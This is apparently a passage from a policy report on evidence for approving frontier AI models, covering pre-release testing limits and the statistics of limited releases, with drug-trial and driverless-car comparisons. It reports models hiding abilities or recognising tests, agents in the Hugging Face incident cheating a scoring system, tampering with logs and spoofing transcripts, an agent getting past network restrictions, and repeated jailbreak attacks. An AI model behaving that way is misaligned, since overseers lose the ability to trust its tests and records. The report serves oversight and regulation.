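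Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training or safeguards. They judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

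The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Doubt about the test methods matters more to a regulator than agreement about the risk. Passing is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably pass too. Suppose officials initially see a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. If 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones pass the tests, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9 percent. If just 10 percent of dangerous models pass, it lowers the chance to about 1 percent. Nobody currently knows which case is closer to the truth.

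A correct conclusion about a model's risk can depend heavily on evidence from after its release, as another METR review shows. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed, but found the company's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It was reassured by later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report since the release that the model had automated a key field of research. Officials deciding whether to allow the release could not have had that last piece of evidence.

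### How far better testing can go

The most direct answer to underperformance is **stronger elicitation**, which means using better tools, better instructions or further training to bring out what a model can do. A model that becomes much better at a task after very little training on it probably had most of the ability already. Carpenter and Ezell expect testers with deeper access to a model to be better at finding its worst behavior, which supports *Certified Safe*'s proposal to give officials full access to the weights.

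Testers can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it, but they can't prove that it lacks one, because a more determined tester might have succeeded. In the Active Site trial, the AI companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do, but the result still depended on how well beginners used the models.

More realistic tests should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Li and colleagues' method also measures how easily models recognize each test, so testers could use it to find and rebuild the least convincing ones. OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by replaying its employees' real coding work. These methods work best for everyday behavior. Tests of the most serious actions will always be partly artificial, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to do something like attack a power grid.

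Artificial settings can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would, because a model that treats everything as a test may be more reckless than usual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was connected to real systems. Officials could not treat a model's behavior in such a setting as a direct measure of how it acts when it has reason to think the consequences are real.

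Reading a model's internal activity could help because it doesn't rely on the model's output. Researchers look for patterns inside the network that correspond to particular concepts, such as deception or being tested. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell wrote that researchers had mostly used such methods on small models, and that recent work had raised the question of whether the methods would yield useful insights about large ones.

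A regulator can already treat a worrying pattern in a model's internals as a good reason to investigate further. To approve a model because a search of its internals found nothing, the regulator would need to know how often such searches miss real problems. It could estimate this by having one team train a model with a hidden flaw and another team look for it. Anthropic draws on its experience with deliberately adversarial training, but from that evidence alone it concludes only that undiscovered severe misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident.

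Arguments that a model is unable to cause a given harm have the best record so far. If a model can't carry out a long attack, officials don't need to know whether it would try. They can also check the claim by giving the model a simpler version of the task and seeing whether it fails.

Testers are running out of tasks that models fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its ability from the results. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's mistakes with subtle instructions, its poor choices in an open-ended research task, and a small amount of information from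 Anthropic.

By November, METR had agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks after that review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

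The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also depends on the model performing as well as it can in tests. If it were underperforming, its low scores would not support that argument. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, the areas where METR found Anthropic's case weakest.

Cotra proposes producing much more evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can check the reasoning instead of trusting an evaluator's overall verdict. This would make it easier to notice when a model can recognize a test, but it would not fix the test. An approval law could require this evidence to be produced and published, with exceptions for results that would help someone build a weapon.

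### What a regulator could expect to find

Safeguard tests call for particular caution because red teaming can prove that a safeguard can fail, but not that it will withstand other people or longer attempts. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red teaming also favors scenarios that testers have already imagined. The table gives a rough judgment for the main hazards, based on the evidence above.

| Hazard | How well tests before release detect it | Why |
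|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Well | Testers can ask many questions and mark the answers |
| Ability to break into test computers | Well, if testers make a serious effort | Success is easy to verify, though failure proves less |
| Safeguards that ordinary users can get around | Well | Red teamers can try the same things before release |
| Practical help to beginners in a laboratory | Poorly | Trials are slow, and the largest one left a wide range of possible effects |
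| Ability to automate weeks of research | Poorly | Testers lack enough tasks that the best models still fail |
| Safeguards that only skilled, persistent attackers can get around | Poorly | A test team has limited time and people |
| Misbehavior that mostly occurs outside tests | Poorly | Frontier models can often recognize a test |
| An ability or goal that a model hides in every test | Not at all from behavior alone | The results look the same as those of a safe model |
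| A kind of harm that nobody has imagined | Not at all, except by luck | Nobody has written a test for it |
| Dangers created by tools invented after release | Not at all | The tools don't exist when the tests take place |

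## How many uses a limited release needs to reveal a rare harm

Tests before release miss some dangers, so many plans for staged approval add a limited release. If nothing goes wrong during it, officials have strong evidence against a harm that occurs once in a thousand uses, but very little against one that occurs once in a billion. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in drug testing, side effects are likely to appear often enough for large-sample statistics to work. The worst AI harms may be much too rare for those methods.

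### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a product has the same small probability, p, of causing a harm, whatever happened in earlier uses. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually ask which value of p would make a clean record so lucky that it had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

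p ≈ 3/n

If a harm does not occur in n uses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero. The 99 percent limit is about 4.6/n.

The same formula gives the number of harm-free uses needed to rule out a given rate of harm. The last column of the table assumes a limited release to 500 organizations that each run 100 sessions a day, or 50,000 a day in total.

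| Rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time at 50,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Under 2 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 60 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 164 years |

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a harm if the harm is real. If one case is enough to identify the cause, the power is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance of harm per use and n is the number of uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has a 63 percent chance of showing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm, but only about a 10 percent chance for a 1-in-10,000 harm and a 0.1 percent chance for a 1-in-1-million harm.

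### Harms that also happen without the product

One case is often not enough to reveal that a product causes a harm. People have heart attacks without taking a new drug, and criminals break into hospital computers without using a new AI model. To detect an increase in such harms, researchers have to compare people who use the product with people who don't.

Let b be the background rate of the harm and p the extra rate that the product causes. With n people in each group, the group using the product should have about np more cases. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary by about √(n(2b + p)). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra harm at the usual 5 percent significance level, np has to be about 2.8 times that variation, which gives:

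n ≈ 7.85(2b + p)/p<sup>2</sup>

| Background rate | People needed in each group to detect an extra 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | About 16 million |

If a harm never happened without the product, 30,000 uses with no instance of it would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. When the background rate is much higher than the rate the product adds, halving the added rate makes the required trial about four times as large. A limited release is therefore much better at revealing a new kind of accident than a small increase in ordinary fraud or hacking.

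### A vaccine that passed its trials

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhea in infants. The United States licensed it in August 1998. It turned out to cause some cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of the bowel slides into the next.

In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. The rate was more than twice as high among vaccinated infants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the vaccine had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39 percent of the time. The package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

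Later studies put the extra risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. At those rates, the vaccine would have caused only one or two cases in the trials.

By June 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses. By early July, a national reporting system had collected 15 cases, 12 of which began within a week of a dose. Chance would have produced 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose, so the raw count looked normal. There were still reasons for concern, because doctors do not report every case and the reported cases clustered soon after the first dose. The system had also received only four reports of the condition after any other vaccine in the previous eight years.

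On July 16, CDC recommended suspending RotaShield while the evidence was still inconclusive. A study of 429 infants with the condition and 1,763 without it then found that vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely to develop it three to seven days after their first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

### Seventy thousand infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. A typical new vaccine is tested on 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing, but Merck enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company planned the trial.

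Even with 60,000 infants, Merck expected only about 8 cases of intussusception if the vaccine was harmless. That was too few to show that the risk was unchanged, so Merck set a looser goal. The relative risk, which is the vaccinated infants' risk divided by the placebo group's, had to have a 95 percent upper limit of 10 or less. An independent board also examined each case as it arrived and could stop the trial once vaccinated infants had significantly more cases.

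In simulations, this design had at least an 85 percent chance of stopping a vaccine like RotaShield and a 6 percent chance of stopping a harmless one. The design depended on a clear definition of the condition and on the RotaShield cases, which had shown when the condition was most likely to occur. Researchers could not have planned such a trial for a harm nobody had thought of.

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2006) reports that 6 of about 34,000 vaccinated infants and 5 of about 34,000 in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the board's repeated checks, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.4. The trial met its goal, but the data were still compatible with a sixfold increase in risk.

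A competing vaccine, Rotarix, also had a trial of more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that trials of this size should have revealed a risk like RotaShield's, and neither did. But once the vaccines were in wide use, studies in several countries found about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. In a group of 34,000, that is about 0.3 to 2 extra cases. The trials were large enough to rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's but too small to detect this lower one.

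### Problems found after approval

RotaShield's problem appeared unusually quickly, within a year. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a 2017 study in which Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they counted 123 new safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and 59 safety communications.

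These events affected 32 percent of the products. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Small, short trials are part of the reason. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. By the rule of three, a trial with 1,000 patients on the drug can rule out only side effects more common than about 1 in 333. A larger trial of the same length would still miss harm that takes years to develop.

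Problems are more common among cancer drugs that the FDA approves early, on limited evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That count is not directly comparable with Downing's because it includes less serious additions to the label. Only 2 of the 52 left the market for safety reasons.

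### A million clean sessions

Suppose a new AI model completes a million sessions in limited release without serious harm. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 harmful events per million sessions. If the public then uses the model for a billion sessions, the clean record is still compatible with up to 3,000 harmful events.

This calculation treats every session as a separate trial, which is sometimes wrong. If 1,000 people ran 1,000 sessions each, and the harm depends on who is using the model, the limited release contained only 1,000 trials. The upper limit is then 3 in 1,000 users, so a general release to 100 million people could affect as many as 300,000.

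The right unit to count is whatever has to change before the harm has a new chance to occur. The table assumes that the 1,000 users work at 50 organizations.

| Harm | Unit to count | Reason | Upper limit after the clean release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deletes the wrong file or gives a wrong drug dose | Session | Each new task is another chance to make the mistake | 3 in 1 million |
| The model encourages a vulnerable person's delusions | User | The risk depends mainly on the person | 3 in 1,000 |
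| The model gets past an employer's access controls | Organization | Everyone at one employer relies on the same controls | About 6 in 100 |
| Every copy of the model acts on the same hidden goal when an opportunity arises | Model | All the sessions tested a single model | No useful limit |

Many harms depend on both the user and the task, so the limit falls between two rows. For deliberate misuse, even the number of users overstates how much a limited release can reveal, because a vetted group is likely to contain few attackers.

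The rule also assumes that someone notices every harmful event. If people notice only a fraction d of them, the chance of a noticed event in each session is pd, and the upper limit on the true rate becomes 3/(nd). With d = 0.1, the upper limit after a million sessions with no noticed harm is 30 events per million instead of 3. Doctors reported only about half of the RotaShield cases, even though most of those infants were seriously ill. An AI model that leaked a password or inserted a subtle flaw into a program might leave no obvious victim.

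Another problem is that developers keep changing their models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that fixing a fault in software can introduce a new one. If experience is the only evidence, they see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time. An AI regulator could reasonably give a lightly modified model some credit for its predecessor's record, but would need reason to think the change had not affected the harm in question.

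### What a slower rollout saves

A limited release can reduce harm as well as provide evidence, because fewer people are using the model when a problem appears. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that:

- p is the chance of a harmful event in each use;
- d is the chance that someone notices an event and recognizes that the model caused it;
- r is the number of uses per day;
- L is the number of days it takes to stop the model after an event is noticed.

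If people have a chance d of noticing each event, the probability that the first one they notice is event number k is (1 − d)<sup>k−1</sup>d, and the average value of k is 1/d. If they notice one event in ten, an average of ten events will happen up to and including the first one they notice. A slower rollout spreads these events over more days but doesn't change their average number.

While the developer works on stopping the model, people use it another rL times and cause about prL more events. The expected total is:

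total events ≈ 1/d + prL

A smaller release reduces only prL, the expected number of harms that occur while the model is being stopped. Suppose a flaw causes harm once in a million sessions, people notice one in ten of those harms, and stopping the model takes 10 days. Suppose also that the model runs 10 million sessions a day in general release and 50,000 in limited release.

| Plan | Events up to the one noticed | Events while stopping | Total |
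|---|---|---|---|
| General release immediately | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Limited release for 90 days, then general release | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| Limited release until someone notices a problem | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| General release immediately, but stopping takes 2.5 hours | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Limited release for 90 days, then general release, with half of all events noticed | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The 90-day stage saves less than one might expect because it usually ends before anyone notices a harmful event. It contains 4.5 million sessions and an average of 4.5 harmful events, but there is only a 36 percent chance that anyone notices one. If no one does, the developer proceeds to general release with the flaw still present. Keeping the release small until someone noticed a problem would take 200 days on average, and the developer would not know in advance that there was a flaw to find.

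Noticing half of the events instead of a tenth raises the chance of catching the flaw during the 90 days to 89 percent. Withdrawing the model quickly also helps a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run after an agent got past its network restrictions. A developer that could withdraw a public model that fast would do nearly as well in this example as one that kept the release small indefinitely. With open weights, events could continue for as long as people used the copies.

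The RotaShield case shows how much harm a delay can do. Ten reports had arrived by June 2, 1999, and CDC recommended suspending the vaccine 44 days later. Infants were getting about 5,500 doses a day on average, so at one extra case per 10,000 doses, the vaccine would have caused about 24 more cases in that time. Many cases were also reported late. CDC knew of 15 shortly before the suspension, but people eventually reported 112 that had begun before mid-August, some of which would have happened without the vaccine.

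Monitoring can detect a harmful event only after it has happened at least once. If a single event would be a catastrophe, this kind of staging cannot prevent it, even with perfect monitoring. Staging can still help if smaller failures give a warning, or if the damage from each event depends on how many copies of the model are running.

### The same problem in software and cars

Engineers met this problem long before frontier AI. Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for its most critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much testing it would take to show that software was that reliable. If a program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

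t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failing and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. For a 50 percent chance of a billion more hours without failure, an engineer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

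Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time. A test on one computer would almost never reveal such a fault, but with 5,000 computers in use, it would appear about once a year.

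AI developers can run simulated sessions much faster than a flight computer can fly. At 1,000 sessions a second, 3 billion would take 35 days. Butler and Finelli agree that testing can work for a system that is rarely used and can be tested quickly. But Littlewood and Strigini, returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), wrote that when simulated tests are easy to run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test setup and the automated judge can be trusted. If the judge wrongly flagged one AI session in a million, people would have 3,000 false alarms to check after 3 billion sessions. If it missed the harm every time, the clean record would be no evidence that the harm is rare. The model might also behave differently in a simulation than in real use.

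Driverless cars are a closer comparison to a limited release, because companies test them on public roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

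*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by people. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. It would need far more miles to measure a modest improvement, such as 20 percent, because it would have to estimate its death rate from observed deaths, not just rule out a high rate.

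Waymo's cars had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, in five metropolitan areas where it offers rides. Waymo reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. This is strong evidence because serious injuries are common enough to count. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused only 2.4 deaths over that distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo's record would be slightly too short to pass the test. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

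Waymo's record shows that a limited release can produce excellent evidence if it is large, lasts for years and concerns a harm that people can count. Nearly all of that evidence came from carrying passengers, so Waymo could not have produced it if a regulator had required it before allowing any service.

### What earlier evidence adds

The rule of three uses no evidence from before a product's trial. Bayesian methods start with an estimate based on that evidence and update it as new results arrive.

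In Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier evidence can count as b clean uses. In the simplest case, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm after n more clean uses is 3/(b + n). With no earlier evidence, b is zero and this is the rule of three. If the earlier evidence is worth 100 million clean uses, a limited release of 1 million only lowers the limit from 3 in 100 million to 3 in 101 million. Nearly all of the confidence then comes from the earlier evidence, so officials would need to examine that evidence much more closely than the release.

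The calculation changes if the model may not have the flaw at all. Suppose tests before release leave a 10 percent chance that a model has a flaw, which would cause harm once in a million sessions. A flawed model has a 37 percent chance of completing a million sessions without harm, whereas a sound one always does. After a million clean sessions, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent:

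(0.10 × 0.37)/(0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90) ≈ 0.04

The expected number of harmful events in the next billion sessions is then about 39, far below the rule of three's upper limit of 3,000. A flaw with a rate near one in a million is about the worst that could remain in this example, because a more frequent one would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would do less harm. But if each event could kill a million people, 39 expected events would be intolerable, and even a one-in-a-billion flaw would matter. A million clean sessions would leave the chance of such a flaw at almost exactly 10 percent.

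The result depends heavily on the initial 10 percent. For the most serious AI harms, that figure would rest on the alignment tests and safeguard tests that METR and others consider weak. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, makes the same point about cars. Its author and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include the precautions a carmaker takes before any driving begins. They consider this version more realistic, but still found strong safety claims hard to prove.

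Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examine how to draw cautious conclusions from an expert's judgment. Suppose an expert is 99.9 percent sure that a system fails less than once in a million uses. In the worst case, the remaining 0.1 percent of doubt covers a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as:

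0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

That is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the rate the expert had in mind. A limited release helps here because even a short one would expose a system that always fails. It would help much less if the expert has overlooked a rare failure.

Engineers can also rely less heavily on one system. Littlewood and Strigini note that in the early 1990s, under guidance for Britain's nuclear industry, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed better protection than that, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

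## Why AI catastrophes are harder to sample than drug side effects

A clean record in a limited release is good evidence about later use only if the later use is similar. Drug trials usually come close to meeting this condition because trial patients have much the same organs as later patients, one patient's liver damage does not cause another's, and many common side effects appear within weeks. The worst AI harms differ in several ways, so researchers have begun to estimate rare failures with methods that go beyond counting observed failures.

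### Early users and later attackers

Vetting makes a limited release safer, but it also excludes the people most likely to misuse the model. Suppose 1 in 100,000 members of the public would use a model to attack computer systems, compared with 1 in 10 million vetted users. A limited release to 10,000 vetted users would include 0.001 attackers on average, while a general release to 100 million people would include 1,000. A year without an attack during the limited release would therefore be almost no evidence about the risk of attacks after a general release.

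Attackers also try repeatedly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied automated attacks that vary a harmful request until the model complies. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method worked less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They also derived a formula for the share of harmful requests that get through:

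share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share after n attempts) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>

Here α describes how quickly the remaining requests succeed, and researchers estimate it from the early attempts. If 40 percent of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 76 percent should succeed after 1,000. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula only covers the attack and requests already measured, so it can't predict how well a method invented after general release will work.

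### Copies that fail together

A drug acts on a different body in each patient, but all the hospitals that use one AI model rely on the same parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one model can affect every application built on it, in several sectors at once.

The table compares two models with the same average number of failures. The first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing at each hospital, independently of the others. The second has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a flaw that makes it fail at every hospital.

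| | Separate failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | About 4 to 16 failures | No failures |
| Worst plausible result | About 20 failures | 10,000 failures |
| Chance that a trial at 50 hospitals reveals a problem | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a trial at 1,000 hospitals reveals a problem | 63% | 0.1% |

A larger trial is much more likely to catch separate failures but no more likely to catch the shared flaw. The figures for the shared flaw are also optimistic because they assume its trigger occurs during the trial.

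Shared weaknesses also make backup systems less useful. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models. These programs also shared many failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the agreement may come from answers the models had seen in training.

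Correlated errors matter when a developer uses one model to monitor another. If each model misses 1 dangerous action in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. If the monitor instead misses half of the actions that the first model misses, both will miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

### Scale, delay and new tools

Some harms require many copies of a model working at the same time. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents in separate, isolated test environments used the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents developed a universal way to cheat on a hacking test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged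 more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this cooperation, however long the tests lasted.

Other harms take longer to appear than a limited release lasts. A model might write software with a flaw that does no damage until an attacker finds it. If attackers take two years on average to find such flaws, and people use the model at a steady rate during a 90-day release, only about 6 percent of the eventual damage will have appeared by the last day.

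Giving a model new tools can create risks that its earlier use could not have revealed. A model without access to payment systems can complete a million sessions without sending money to the wrong person, but that record would be little help to a bank that later lets the model make transfers.

### Harms that nobody traces to the model

A doctor who sees an unexpected illness can ask which drugs the patient takes. A fraud victim usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote the message that deceived them, and the criminal has no reason to report it, so the bank records the case as ordinary fraud.

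Even the developer's own records can be misleading. Greenblatt found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. A developer that wants to count harmful events therefore needs records that the model can't alter.

Even perfect records of a harm such as an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent it, so officials also need evidence from cases where the harm did not happen.

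### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query comes to producing a harmful answer. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that it refuses once might succeed on one attempt in a million. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger release:

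1. The developer collects queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison, and estimates the elicitation probability p of each.
2. It takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities and converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean greater danger.
3. For each of these scores, it finds S, the fraction of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics used to study record events such as floods, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line.
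4. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, the developer sets S to 1/n, reads the score from the line and converts it back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. In the simplified example below, the developer measures the first two probabilities and forecasts the rest. From 100 queries to 1,000, the highest probability rises from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the exponent shrinks by a third, and it shrinks by a third again at each later step.

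| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one works on a single try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 15 |

If the developer had tried each of the 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. Yet the forecast is that the most effective of a million queries would produce a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries.

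Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was about 50-fold. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

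Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of full answers. In a smaller test with full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, the same ratio as between a million sessions in limited release and a billion in general release. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Forecasting public misuse from vetted users' sessions would break that assumption.

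Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can also fail on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

Their explanation is that a small test may contain no examples of a rare but especially dangerous kind of prompt, so the line describes only the common kinds. A better line may not help, because common prompts can contain little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

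### Estimating the rate of rare answers

These forecasts depend on knowing how often each query produces harm, and measuring that can take a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions. When each model gave only its most likely answer, 0.3 to 16.6 percent of the questions produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 answers to each question, 17.9 to 99.5 percent had produced at least one.

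To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change:

estimated rate = average of h × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Researchers who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

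The results also show that the rate for one question is a poor guide to the rate for similar questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated 1-in-8-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 28 percent with the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings.

Later methods can estimate the rates of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's parameters to make the event more common. They tested two small models on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true rates they could check. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its estimates could still be off by a factor of about 16. Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the altered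 model rarely produces one of the main ways the harm can happen.

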